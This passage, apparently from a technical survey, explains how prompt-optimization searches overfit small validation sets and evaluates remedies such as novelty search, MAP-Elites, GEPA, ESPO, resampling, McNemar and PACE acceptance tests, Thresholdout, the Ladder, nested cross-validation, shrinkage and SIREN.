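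An ordinary search rewards robots for ending close to the goal of a maze. If the maze has dead ends near the goal, robots that get stuck there score well. A robot on the right route first has to move away from the goal, so it scores badly and the search discards it. Novelty search instead rewards robots for ending where no earlier robot has ended. Once robots have filled the dead ends, new ones earn a reward only by ending elsewhere in the maze. In mazes of this kind, novelty search did significantly better than rewarding closeness to the goal.

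The usual measure of novelty is the average distance from a candidate x to its k nearest neighbours, μ₁ to μ_k, among the candidates seen so far:

$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathrm{dist}(x, \mu_i).$$

For the robot, the distance is how far apart two robots ended up. For prompts, it could be the difference in wording or the share of messages that the task model answers differently under the two prompts. If a prompt's three nearest neighbours differ from it on 10%, 20% and 30% of messages, its novelty is 20%.

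Novelty alone is a poor way to choose prompts, since a string of random words would be very novel. Woolley and Stanley note that novelty search can explore large spaces without finding good solutions. Prompt searches therefore combine novelty with the validation score.

### MAP-Elites

Quality-diversity search looks for a collection of candidates that are good and different from one another. Its most widely used algorithm, MAP-Elites, stores them in a grid called an archive. The bank could sort its prompts by length and number of worked examples, so that one cell holds prompts under 100 words with no examples and another holds prompts of 100 to 200 words with two examples.

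Each cell keeps only the highest-scoring prompt of its kind. At each step, the search picks a stored prompt at random, changes it, scores the result and finds its cell. The new prompt goes into the archive if that cell is empty or holds a lower-scoring prompt, which it replaces. A short prompt that scores 70% can therefore survive even if a long one scores 80%, and one of its descendants may eventually beat both.

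### Dead ends and noisy scores

In the maze, the robot's distance from the goal misleads the search because the robot has to move away from the goal before it can reach it. The distance is already measured accurately, so measuring it more precisely wouldn't help. A validation set of 16 messages causes a different problem, because the score itself is inaccurate and more messages would correct it.

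Prompt search can reach dead ends. A prompt with 20 detailed rules may be hard to improve by adding another, while a simpler prompt that scores lower today could become better after a few rewrites. A novelty reward might improve the final prompt by helping the search find the simpler one, so a better final prompt isn't evidence that the reward reduced overfitting.

### What diversity does to the winner's curse

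Hu and Tang's model shows how diversity could help with noise. The shrinkage factor is the share of the winner's lead that is real, and it depends on the spread in the candidates' true accuracy (s) and the noise specific to each candidate. The table applies the model to rounds of four candidates. All figures except the factor are in points.

| Spread s | Specific noise | Shrinkage factor | Real lead | Winner's curse |
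|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 0.10 | 0.7 | 5.9 |
| 6 | 6 | 0.50 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| 2 | 9 | 0.05 | 0.4 | 9.0 |
| 6 | 9 | 0.31 | 3.4 | 7.7 |

If diversity raises the spread in candidate quality from 2 points to 6 and changes nothing else, the winner is much better and its score is less inflated. The winner's real lead over the average candidate rises by 3.7 points, so if the unusual candidates lower the average by more than that, the winner is worse than it would have been without the added diversity.

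Diversity is also likely to increase the specific noise, because candidates that agree on fewer messages share less of their luck. Suppose candidates are scored on 16 messages, and any two are about equally accurate, but on 10% of messages one is right and the other is wrong. The specific noise is then about 5.6 percentage points. If that share is 30%, the noise rises to 9.7 points.

Two prompts that disagree on 10% of messages can differ in accuracy by at most 10 points, so candidates need some disagreement to differ in quality. But two prompts can disagree on 30% of messages and be equally accurate. A reward for disagreement can therefore produce the situation in the third row of the table, where the candidates have different luck but similar quality. In the fourth row, the candidates differ more in both luck and quality, so the search returns a better prompt with a more inflated score.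 If the diversity comes from adding candidates, the real lead and the winner's curse grow together, and going from four candidates to eight raises both by 38%.

The reward can also narrow the gap between validation and held-out scores if the search uses it to make the final choice. Suppose the novelty bonus is unrelated to accuracy and varies between candidates as much as their scores do. Choosing the highest total of score and bonus then cuts both the winner's curse and the chosen prompt's true advantage over the average candidate by 29%. The gap narrows only because the scores have less influence on the choice. A prompt chosen at random would have no gap on average, but it would also be no better on average than the other candidates.

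### How GEPA chooses parents

GEPA uses diversity to decide which prompts to rewrite. It keeps any prompt that has the best score on at least one validation item, unless another prompt does at least as well on every item and better on some. It then picks the prompt to rewrite at random from those left, favouring prompts that are best on more items.

Suppose prompt A gets messages 1 to 12 right and prompt B gets messages 9 to 16 right. A search that always rewrites the top-scoring prompt would choose A every time. GEPA would choose A 60% of the time and B 40%, because A is best or tied for best on 12 messages and B on 8. GEPA would discard a third prompt that gets only messages 1 to 10 right, since A gets all of those right and two more.

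Agrawal and colleagues compared this rule with two others using Qwen3 8B, keeping the rest of the search the same. One always extended the prompt with the highest average score, and the other, beam search, kept the four highest-scoring prompts. The table gives scores on the benchmarks' test items. HoVer is a fact-checking benchmark.

| Parent rule | HotpotQA | IFBench | HoVer | PUPA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
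| No search (seed prompt) | 42.3 | 36.9 | 35.3 | 80.8 | 48.8 |
| Always the top scorer | 58.3 | 30.4 | 45.3 | 85.5 | 54.9 |
| Beam search, top four | 57.3 | 36.4 | 41.0 | 81.1 | 54.0 |
| GEPA's rule | 62.3 | 38.6 | 52.3 | 91.9 | 61.3 |

GEPA's rule for choosing parent prompts doubled the average gain, from about 6 points to 12. Keeping the four top-scoring prompts did no better than keeping one, so the benefit probably came from having different parents and not just more of them. This is the best evidence that diversity helps prompt search, because the comparison changed only that rule.

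Agrawal and colleagues attribute the rule's advantage to avoiding dead ends. In the search they illustrate, always extending the top-scoring prompt produced one better prompt, then used the rest of the budget failing to improve it. Noise could also have contributed, because a prompt that scored highest by luck is a poor one to keep extending. The test scores alone aren't enough to determine whether the rule helped by avoiding dead ends, by reducing the effect of noise, or both.

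The rule doesn't prevent overfitting in the final choice, which is still the prompt with the highest validation average. With 16 items, Hu and Tang's GEPA runs overstated their gains on TREC and Banking77 by about 18 to 20 points. Being best on a single item is also weak evidence of quality, so some prompts will become parents by luck.

### Diverse proposals in ESPO

Another way to get diversity is to write candidates by several methods. *ESPO* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) first has a language model sort all the training errors into a few patterns, whereas GEPA looks at only a few errors at a time. ESPO then uses four methods to write candidates. One fixes the causes of the observed errors, another shortens the prompt, a third softens or removes rules that cause mistakes, and the last adds facts about the subject. Finally, the search merges and refines the best candidates, keeping at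 most ten.

The experiments used 30 validation items and 500 held-out items for each of seven benchmarks, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the task model. ESPO averaged 74.7% on the held-out items, compared with 70.9% for GEPA. The table shows Liu and colleagues' results from adding ESPO's parts to GEPA one at a time. The last column includes Tweet, a benchmark on the sentiment of tweets.

| Added to GEPA | Tweet | Average of seven benchmarks |
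|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 68.6% | 70.9% |
| Four ways of writing candidates | 67.4% | 72.4% |
| Resampling the validation items | 72.2% | 72.5% |
| Sorting all training errors | 70.6% | 73.2% |
| All three (ESPO) | 74.8% | 74.7% |

Diversity alone lowered accuracy on Tweet by 1.2 points but raised the seven-benchmark average by 1.5 points. Liu and colleagues interpret the drop on Tweet as confirming that diversity is harmful without more reliable selection. But when they combined diversity with resampling, Tweet accuracy was 67.6%, still below that of plain GEPA.

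Both differences could easily be noise, because each came from a single run per benchmark. Three configurations appear to have been run twice on Tweet for separate comparisons, and the two results for each configuration differ by 1.4 to 3.4 points. Judging by how much GEPA's results varied between repeats, the difference between two seven-benchmark averages has a standard error of about 1 point.

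The four methods also looked more different on the validation set than the evidence supports. Liu and colleagues point out that no method was best on every benchmark. But on the six benchmarks scored by counting correct answers, the best method tied for first or led by one item out of 30.

On held-out items, results from different methods had a correlation of 0.48. At that correlation, two prompts that are each 75% accurate would disagree on about 20% of items. With 30 validation items, the noise specific to each prompt would have a standard deviation of 5.7 points, and the best of ten equally good prompts would score almost 9 points above their average by chance.

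### Resampling the same 30 items

ESPO guards against this luck with the bootstrap, a statistical method that draws new samples from existing data. It draws 30 items with replacement from the 30 validation items, so some appear more than once and others not at all, and finds the prompt that scores best on that sample. It repeats this 20 times, with a new sample each time, and returns the prompt that scored best most often.

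Liu and colleagues argue that this reduces selection error. In their theorem, the error shrinks in proportion to

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln K}{n B}},$$

where K is the number of methods for writing prompts, n the number of validation items and B the number of resamples. By this formula, 20 resamples of 30 items would be as informative as 600 items. The bank could resample its 16 labelled messages 1,000 times and never need to label another one.

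That can't be right, because resampling adds no information about other messages. The proof assumes that the truly best prompt wins more than half of the resamples. If it does, more resamples make it more likely to win the overall vote. But that depends on the original 30 items, which may favour a worse prompt.

Suppose prompt A has a true accuracy of 75% and prompt B has 70%. On the 30 validation items, A alone gets two right, B alone gets four right, and they have the same result on the other 24. With prompts that disagree this often, B scores higher on about one in five validation sets of this size. In resamples of these 30 items, B wins about 73% of the time, A wins 15%, and the rest are ties. With 1,000 resamples, the search is almost certain to return B, even though A is more accurate.

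With more than two candidates, the top scorer can also lose the vote. If three similar prompts each win 22% of the resamples and a dissimilar fourth wins 34%, the fourth wins the vote even if it has the lowest score. The vote thus acts as a small novelty reward in the final choice.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't verify the assumption for each benchmark, and they present the theorem as motivation rather than a tight guarantee. Their measurements don't show a clear benefit either. On Tweet, accuracy was 73.8% with one resample, 74.0% with 10 and 74.8% with 20 or 30, a range of five tweets out of 500. Resampling is still useful for showing how uncertain a ranking is. In the example, B's 73% share of wins suggests that its lead over A is weak.

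### Lucky prompts in an archive

An archive keeps the highest-scoring prompt in each cell, and each of those scores can be high by luck. Suppose a search fills 25 cells by testing 20 prompts per cell on 50 items each, and all 500 prompts have a true accuracy of 70%. If their scores are independent, the prompt stored in a typical cell will score about 82%, and the best in the archive about 88%. The best score would be the same without an archive, because it would still be the highest of the 500.

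In *Diverse Prompts*, Santos, Julia and Nascimento (2025) used MAP-Elites to search for prompts on seven reasoning tasks with four small models. They varied features such as the number of examples, the length and the number of reasoning steps requested. They scored each prompt on 50 items and counted the cells (combinations of feature values) that contained a prompt scoring above 55%. More than 60% of the cells contained such a prompt in 21 of 28 runs with MAP-Elites, compared with six of 28 with random sampling.

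Those counts may include many prompts that scored well by luck. Six of the tasks had two possible answers, so guessing gets about half the items right. A prompt with a true accuracy of 50% has a 24% chance of scoring above 55% on 50 items. If ten such prompts fall in the same cell, there is a 94% chance that at least one scores above 55%, assuming independent scores.

The seventh task had three possible answers, so a guessing prompt would almost never reach 55%. On this task, MAP-Elites and random sampling both filled exactly 20% of the cells with all four models. Almost no prompt containing examples did well on it, so there may have been no more good prompts to find, and luck may not explain this result. Santos and colleagues didn't report accuracy on held-out items, so their study can't show whether the archive's prompts were as good as their scores suggested.

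Flageat and Cully measured this problem directly in *Uncertain Quality-Diversity* (2023), running MAP-Elites on four simulated robots whose results varied between trials. Some had noisy measurements, while others started from slightly different positions each time. Ordinary MAP-Elites tests each controller once and keeps the one with the highest score in each cell. Flageat and Cully retested each stored controller 512 times to find out how good it really was.

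Many solutions turned out to be worse than their scores suggested. Ordinary MAP-Elites overestimated the quality of its archive more than any other method compared. On a two-legged walking robot, its archive was actually worse than one filled with randomly generated controllers. Flageat and Cully explain that MAP-Elites keeps making small changes to the same controllers, so it tests many similar ones until one scores well by luck.

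Testing every new controller several times from the start of the search wasn't a reliable fix. With a fixed budget, the search could try fewer new controllers, and with the smallest budget it did worse than ordinary MAP-Elites. On the hardest task, a four-legged robot, two methods did better than all the others. Both retested the controllers in the archive after each round and averaged their results, which quickly removed those that had scored well by luck. One also tested newcomers more times as the search went on, which gave slightly better results but took longer. On the other three tasks, the best method kept several controllers per cell and let newcomers replace any of them, including those with better scores.

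A prompt archive could use the same idea, but it would need new labelled items. Restarting a robot changes its starting position and therefore its luck, but rerunning a prompt on the same 16 messages mostly gives the same answers. The bank could hold back some labelled messages, add a few after each round, and test every stored prompt on them. A new prompt would have to answer the same messages before replacing a stored one.

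### Using novelty to decide which prompts to score

Novelty can also help a search decide which prompts to score on the full validation set. In *Explore More, Validate Less*, Zhou and Cheng (2026) first build a pool of 100 prompts using only training items. A rewrite enters the pool if it beats its parent on the three training items used to write it. The search then scores up to 20 of the 100 prompts on the full validation set and returns the one with the highest score.

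They compared two ways of choosing the 20 prompts. The first picked them at random but always included the seed prompt. The second started with five random prompts and chose the remaining 15 one at a time, giving a weight of 0.4 to a predicted score and 0.6 to novelty. A small neural network predicted the score from the prompt's text. Novelty was one minus the similarity to the closest prompt already scored, which is the earlier formula with k = 1.

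Across two models and five benchmarks, the novelty method had higher test accuracy in five comparisons and lower accuracy in the other five. The differences ranged from a loss of 1.4 points to a gain of 3.6, with an average gain of 0.7 and a standard error of about 0.5, so a small benefit is possible.

Even a clear advantage would be hard to attribute to novelty, because Zhou and Cheng didn't test novelty and prediction separately. Their novelty measure also compares only the wording of prompts, and very differently worded prompts can produce the same answers. Most importantly, their validation sets had 300 items, or 122 for one benchmark, so sampling noise was much smaller than with 16 or 30 items. The experiment therefore tests whether novelty helps a search use its validation budget, but doesn't test whether it protects the search from a small validation set.

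None of these four prompt studies isolates the effect of a novelty reward on small-sample overfitting. An experiment would need to run the same search with and without the reward, keep the number of candidates equal, and repeat both versions with small and large validation sets. It would also need to report the final prompt's held-out accuracy and its inflation, since a reward can reduce inflation just by making the search choose worse prompts.

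## Held-out checks, acceptance tests and corrected scores

A small validation set can inflate the gain reported by a prompt search and lead the search to choose a worse prompt. A final check on unused items, nested cross-validation and corrected scores make the reported gain more accurate but don't change which prompt is chosen. Stricter rules for accepting a rewrite do affect which prompt is chosen, though the logged scores can still be too high. Two methods from 2015, the reusable holdout and the Ladder, try to address both problems by limiting how much information the search gets from its scores.

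### A final check on unused items

The simplest fix is to score the seed prompt and the final prompt on held-out items after the search ends. This gives an unbiased estimate of the gain.

Hu and Tang tested this on their loops. They took each loop's prompt after 19 rounds, estimated its gain over the seed in several ways, and compared each estimate with the gain on 300 held-out items. The table shows the typical (root-mean-square) error in points.

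| Source of the reported gain | Extra model calls | 16 validation items | 64 validation items | 256 validation items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The loop's own validation scores | 0 | 15.5 | 9.0 | 4.7 |
| Check on 16 unused items | 32 | 10.7 | 11.9 | 12.3 |
| Check on 64 unused items | 128 | 5.7 | 6.3 | 6.7 |
| Check on 128 unused items | 256 | 4.4 | 4.9 | 5.1 |

With 16 validation items, the gains reported by the loops were too high by 10.8 points on average. Checking both prompts on 64 unused items removed that bias and cut the typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. The check took 128 model calls, a tenth of the 1,280 that such a loop uses to score candidates.

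A single check is still imprecise. In these runs, the typical error was almost as large as the average true gain of 6.2 points, though some of that error comes from the 300 comparison items, which are themselves a sample. Hu and Tang estimate that measuring a gain of a few points would take a few hundred items. With 256 validation items, the loop's own figure was closer to the truth than a 64-item check, even though it was 1.8 points too high on average.

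The bank could instead have added the 64 labels to the validation set. That would have left more bias in the reported score, but on TREC the greedy loops found prompts that were 5 to 6 points better with 64 validation items than with 16. A final check can't improve the prompt unless it leads the bank to go back to the seed.

The check also works only once. Suppose the bank runs ten searches, checks every final prompt on the same 64 messages and keeps the one with the largest gain. If none of the ten is better than the seed and each check has an error of 5.7 points, the best will still appear to gain about 9 points if the errors are independent, or about 6 if the prompts share half their noise. Choosing a prompt this way turns the 64 messages into a second validation set. The same thing happens more slowly when someone adjusts the search after a disappointing result and checks again. In either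 case, the bank needs new messages to get an unbiased figure.

### Stricter rules for accepting a rewrite

Acceptance rules stricter than greedy acceptance require more evidence. This evidence comes from discordant items, which are answered correctly with only one of the two prompts. The example below uses 64 validation messages, split into two halves.

| Result | First 32 messages | Last 32 messages | All 64 |
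|---|---|---|---|
| Only the rewrite is right | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Only the incumbent is right | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Both right or both wrong | 25 | 28 | 53 |

The rewrite gets seven more messages right, a gain of 10.9 points, so the greedy rule accepts it.

The exact McNemar test calculates how often luck alone would produce such a lead. If the prompts were equally good, each discordant message would be equally likely to favour either one, like a coin toss. Eleven tosses give nine or more heads 3.3% of the time. That is below the usual 5% limit, so the rewrite passes this test too. With 16 messages, the smallest gain that could pass is 31 points, from five wins and no losses.

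Select-then-confirm uses the first half of the messages to pick the best rewrite of the round and the second half to check it. The rewrite in the table leads by 3 to 1 on the second half, so the rule accepts it. In the first round, the winner's curse does not affect the result on the second half, because the rule did not use that half to pick the winner. The drawback is that each step has only half the messages.

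A calibrated threshold uses the earlier formula for how large a measured gain should be, with the average and spread of true gains taken from pilot runs. In Hu and Tang's pilot, later rewrites of the smallest model's Banking77 prompt had an average true gain of −4.6 points, with a spread of 5.1. With the noise in the table, a single rewrite would need a measured gain of 4.4 points, so the rule accepts this one. With 16 messages and the same rate of disagreement, it would need 17.7 points, which rounds up to three messages. The rule Hu and Tang ran also accounted for the other rewrites in the round.

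### Betting on the discordant items

*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) treats the decision to accept a rewrite as a series of bets. The test starts with a wealth of 1 and stakes half of its current wealth on the rewrite at every discordant item. A win multiplies the wealth by 1.5 and a loss by 0.5. The search accepts the rewrite as soon as the wealth reaches 20, and rejects it if the items run out first.

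In the example, six wins and one loss on the first half leave a wealth of 5.7. Three more wins can raise it to 19.2 at most, and the second loss halves it. PACE therefore rejects a rewrite that the other rules accept.

With a limit of 20, a rewrite that is no better than the incumbent has at most a 5% chance of passing. If the prompts are equally good, the bets are fair, so the average wealth stays at 1 however the bettor decides when to stop. If the wealth reached 20 in more than one comparison out of 20, someone who always stopped there would average more than 1, which is impossible in a fair game. This bound, called Ville's inequality, lets the search stop whenever the evidence is strong enough. Running a McNemar test after every item and stopping at the first result below 5% would accept useless rewrites more than 5% of the time.

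The 5% limit applies to one rewrite at a time. A run that tests 20 useless rewrites may accept one on average, and ZayxShawn claims no guarantee for the run as a whole. Hu and Tang add that the limits of both PACE and the McNemar test assume a rewrite fixed in advance and fresh items. Picking the best of four rewrites before testing violates the assumption that the rewrite was fixed in advance. If four useless rewrites are tested independently at the 5% level, there is a 19% chance that at least one passes. Items reused from round to round are also no longer fresh.

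PACE did well in its own experiments. In one, ZayxShawn added a harmful instruction to a GSM8K prompt, so that removing it would bring a large real gain. The experiment used 40 validation items for the search and judged each accepted rewrite on 120 separate items. The table gives averages over five runs.

| Task model | Rule | Rewrites accepted per run | Share with no real gain | Held-out gain (points) |
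|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Greedy | 3.4 | 42% | 57 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | PACE | 1.0 | 0% | 57 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Greedy | 3.0 | 30% | 54 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | PACE | 1.0 | 0% | 74 |

PACE found the planted improvement every time and accepted nothing else. It needed about 18% fewer model calls because it could stop early. The 20-point lead with the larger model is within the noise, since the greedy runs varied by 30 points. An ordinary paired test on a fixed number of items matched PACE's accuracy on both models, so the experiment is stronger evidence for strict testing than for betting.

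In the other experiment, there was no large gain to find, and the task model picked its answers partly at random. Greedy loops accepted 13 to 21 rewrites per run, of which 72% to 100% brought no real gain. The smallest model's prompt lost 4.9 points, while changes for the two larger models were zero or within the noise. PACE accepted at most one rewrite in every three runs, and accuracy hardly changed.

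### Why strict rules did not improve whole runs

Hu and Tang compared three of these rules, not including PACE, with the greedy rule in their pre-registered runs. The table covers the runs that used 16 validation items, with eight runs for each of four combinations of model and task.

| Rule | Rewrites accepted in 32 runs | Harmful ones among them | Average held-out gain (points) | Average inflation (points) |
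|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 69 | 19 | 7.2 | 16.7 |
| McNemar test | 3 | 0 | 2.0 | 4.1 |
| Select-then-confirm | 31 | 5 | 5.6 | 13.1 |
| Calibrated threshold | 50 | 15 | 5.0 | 15.9 |

No rule beat greedy acceptance. The calibrated threshold and select-then-confirm each ended about 2 points behind it (p = 0.06 and 0.19). For the calibrated threshold, the 95% interval ran from 4.3 points worse to 0.1 better, so a meaningful benefit is unlikely. Much of its shortfall came from GSM8K, where the calibration used a single pilot run.

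These results agree with ZayxShawn's on harmful rewrites. More than a quarter of the rewrites that the greedy loops accepted were harmful, while the McNemar test accepted no harmful ones. But the test also rejected nearly all the good rewrites. On TREC, where real improvements were available, this reduced the gain by 7.4 points with the smaller model and 12.3 with the larger.

The size of the available gains explains most of the difference between the two studies. A rewrite can pass PACE only if it wins at least eight more items than it loses. A planted gain of 57 points is about 23 items out of 40, so it passes easily. With 16 items, a lead of eight is a gain of 50 points, which almost no ordinary rewrite achieves. When ZayxShawn planted a smaller improvement of about 18 points, PACE kept 14 of those points. The greedy rule kept all 18, but 17% of the rewrites it accepted were harmful. In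 the experiment with no large gain to find, rejecting every rewrite was nearly the best a rule could do.

Lock-in may explain some of the rest. Hu and Tang found that calibrated thresholds improved single decisions on fresh items, mainly by accepting fewer rewrites. In a whole run with reused items, lock-in may already partly have that effect. The effect may be weaker when the task model's answers are random, as in PACE's second experiment, because an incumbent prompt can lose its lucky score when it is tested on the same items again.

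Strict acceptance tests reduce gains less when the validation set is larger. With 64 validation items, the average gain was 7.7 points with the McNemar test and 9.3 with the greedy rule. On GSM8K, loops using the McNemar test gained 2.7 points, while the greedy loops lost 1.1.

An acceptance test can only reject a rewrite, and this may matter less than having several rewrites to choose from. In *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, validation helped when it was used to choose among five rewrites, but had no detectable benefit when it was used to accept or reject single ones. Accuracy tended to rise as the number of rewrites per step increased from one to five (p = 0.0025). In 24 other set-ups in the same study, with 50 validation questions and three rewrites per step, searches with validation did not significantly improve on searches without it. This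 is weak evidence that validation doesn't help, because each set-up had only five validated runs and so an 18% chance of detecting even a large effect.

### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues proposed the reusable holdout in 2015 so that analysts could consult the same held-out data many times. The analyst has full access to the training items but learns about the held-out items only through an algorithm called Thresholdout, described in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). In a prompt search, Thresholdout would handle each new prompt as follows.

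Thresholdout computes the prompt's accuracy on the training items and on the held-out items, then compares the difference with a threshold, adding noise to the comparison. If the difference is below the threshold, it returns the training accuracy. If the difference is above the threshold, it returns the held-out accuracy with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. It stops answering when the budget runs out.

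Suppose the threshold is 4 points. If a prompt scores 75% on the training messages and 73% on the held-out ones, the check returns 75%, which reveals very little about the held-out messages. If a prompt scores 88% on the training messages because the proposer wrote rules for them, but only 72% on the held-out ones, the check returns a score near 72%. This shows that the prompt overfitted, and the search can choose another.

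The noise comes from differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics without revealing much about any single record. If swapping one message hardly changes the probability of any answer, the search can't tailor its prompts to particular messages. This guarantees that, with high probability, every answer is within a chosen distance of the prompt's true accuracy, even if each prompt depends on all earlier answers. The number of held-out items required grows only with the logarithm of the number of prompts, but roughly with the square root of the budget. Equivalently, *The Generic Holdout* (2018) reports that the number of overfitted hypotheses the method can handle grows with the square of the number of held-out items.

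Thresholdout works poorly on a small set because its noise has to hide the effect of any one message. With 16 messages, one message changes the accuracy by about 6 points. Noise on that scale has a standard deviation of about 9 points and gives only modest protection for a single answer. With 1,000 messages, the corresponding standard deviation is 0.14 points. Thresholdout also can't remove ordinary sampling error, which is large with only 16 messages.

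### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's Ladder defends a leaderboard against the majority-vote attack by changing the published best score only when a new entry beats it by more than a fixed step. The leaderboard then publishes the new score, rounded to the nearest multiple of that step.

With a step of 5 points and a published best of 70%, an entry that scores 73% gets the reply 70%, and one that scores 77% raises the published score to 75%. An attacker who submits random labellings gets the same reply to nearly all of them, so the attacker can't tell which ones scored above average and has almost no information to use in the majority vote.

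The guarantee covers only the published best score, which stays close to the true accuracy of the best entry so far. This follows from the counting argument for comparison-based searches. With 5-point steps, the published score can rise at most 20 times, so over 80 prompts the possible sequences of replies could lead a search to about 2 × 10²¹ different prompts. For a fixed list of that many prompts, the error bound is 32 points with 256 items and 5 points with 10,000. With 16 items it exceeds 100 points, so it guarantees nothing. If the step size suits the number of items, the error in Blum and Hardt's guarantee shrinks roughly with the cube root of that number, so halving the error takes about eight times as many items.

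In a greedy loop, the Ladder would act much like a fixed acceptance threshold, so it could reject small real improvements, as the McNemar test did on TREC. None of the experiments above used the Ladder or Thresholdout, so the case for using them in prompt search is theoretical.

### Nested cross-validation

Someone with 50 labelled messages may not want to hold any of them out of the search. Nested cross-validation uses all of them for both searching and checking, but it requires running the search several times.

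The bank divides its messages into five groups of ten. It sets the first group aside, runs the whole search on the other 40 messages, and scores the returned prompt on the first group. It repeats this for each group and averages the five scores. Finally, it runs the search on all 50 messages to get the prompt it will use.

Researchers often picked an algorithm's settings by cross-validation and then reported the winning cross-validation score as its performance. *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation* (Cawley and Talbot, 2010) showed that the resulting bias could be as large as the differences between algorithms that researchers wanted to measure. The remedy is to repeat every choice, including the choice of settings, inside each outer split. In a prompt search, the held-out group in each outer split therefore can't supply worked examples,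 failures for the proposer or validation scores.

The result estimates the search procedure's average performance with 40 messages, and the final prompt may be better or worse than that average. This matters when the search is erratic, as greedy loops with 16 validation items were. The estimate also rests on only 50 labels, so at 70% accuracy its standard error is at least 6.5 percentage points. The bank also has to run six searches instead of one.

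### Shrinking the reported gain

A search can correct the gains it reports by shrinking each one, which requires no new labels. Hu and Tang showed how to estimate the shrinkage factor from the search's own records. The search subtracts the noise specific to each rewrite from the spread in the measured gains and treats the rest as real differences in quality.

Shrinkage worked well on average for single rounds. In the runs that allowed a check, the winner's lead over the other rewrites with 16 items was 5.0 points larger than its held-out lead before shrinkage and within 0.6 points of it afterward.

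Shrinkage worked less well for the total gain of a run. With 16 validation items, it cut the average bias from 10.8 points to 0.7, but the typical error fell only from 15.5 to 10.7, the same as for a check on 16 unused items. Under greedy acceptance, the remaining bias ranged from −8.5 to 5.8 points depending on the model and task. Shrinkage removed too much on TREC, where the early gains were real, and too little on Banking77 and GSM8K. The luck accumulated in the incumbent's score shifts the measured gains of all rewrites together, so comparing the rewrites with one another can't detect it. With 256 validation items, shrinkage slightly increased the typical error, from 4.7 points to 5.3.

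### SIREN

*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes SIREN, a correction applied after a search has finished. SIREN takes the shortlist of prompts the search kept and a pool of items the search didn't use. It splits the pool in half at random, uses one half to give each prompt a weight and the other to measure the weighted average accuracy, then averages the results over ten such splits. It also calculates a confidence interval that allows for the uncertainty in the weights.

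The weights depend on the scores s through the softmax function,

$$w_k = \frac{e^{s_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/\tau}}.$$

A small τ puts nearly all the weight on the top-scoring prompt. The main experiments used τ = 1, which gives prompts similar weights because accuracy lies between 0 and 1. For example, two prompts that score 80% and 70% get weights of 52.5% and 47.5%. The result is therefore close to the plain average of the shortlist, which can differ from the accuracy of the top prompt that most people would use.

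The main comparison tested 11 models and two kinds of search on maths and law questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. The reference value was the accuracy of SIREN's own weighted mixture. The highest score on the pool was 1.0 to 3.1 points above that value on average, while SIREN was within 0.2 points. But Zhang and colleagues also compared each method with the quantity it was meant to estimate, and the typical error was then 0.22 points for the highest score and 0.24 for SIREN. In 165 of 176 cases, both were right about whether the search had improved on the default prompt.

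SIREN's intervals have a clearer advantage. When two prompts were nearly tied in simulations, intervals based on picking a single winner contained the true value 89.8% of the time instead of the intended 95%. Intervals based on softmax weights contained it between 93.7% and 96.0% of the time. The theory behind the intervals assumes a large pool of unused items, so SIREN can't help someone who has only a few.

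### What luck alone would produce

A quick way to judge a reported gain is to compare it with the gain that the best of k equally good prompts would show by chance. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* simulates that chance gain. It takes the item-by-item score differences between the winning prompt and the seed and shifts them to average zero. It then flips their signs at random and averages them to get one gain produced by luck alone. The simulation draws k such gains, keeps the largest, and repeats this 20,000 times.

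The table shows the two GEPA searches described earlier and two SkillOpt searches. All four used DeepSeek V4 Flash, one of the study's two models. SkillOpt is an optimiser that edits a document of advice placed in front of the task. All figures are on a 100-point scale, but the rows use different accuracy measures.

| Search | Items | Candidates | Measured gain | Median gain from luck | Exceeded by luck 5% of the time | Change on test items |
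|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, HotpotQA | 100 | 9 | 1.3 | 2.6 | 4.6 | −0.8 |
| SkillOpt, HotpotQA | 100 | 20 | 0.8 | 5.9 | 9.1 | −6.2 |
| GEPA, MATH-500 | 100 | 3 | 6.0 | 1.9 | 4.9 | +4.4 |
| SkillOpt, MATH-500 | 50 | 20 | 6.0 | 6.2 | 9.8 | +0.4 |

On MATH-500, SkillOpt reported the same 6-point gain as GEPA. But with 20 candidates and 50 items, luck typically produces a gain of that size, and almost none of the reported gain remained on the test items.

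The study also gives a shortcut, which multiplies the standard error of a gain by √(2 ln k), where k is the number of candidates. The result is too high when k is small. For GEPA's three candidates on MATH-500, the shortcut gives 3.4 points, while the simulated median is 1.9.

The simulation treats the candidates as independent. Real rewrites share many of their mistakes, so luck can raise the best score less than the simulation assumes, while adaptive reuse can let luck raise it more. Passing the comparison therefore doesn't guarantee a real improvement. With the study's other model, Qwen3.8-27B, SkillOpt raised the score on the HotpotQA selection items by 15.6 points, but the score on the test items fell by 3.2 points. The study kept no luck distribution for that run, though the selection gain is far above the 9.1 points in the table.
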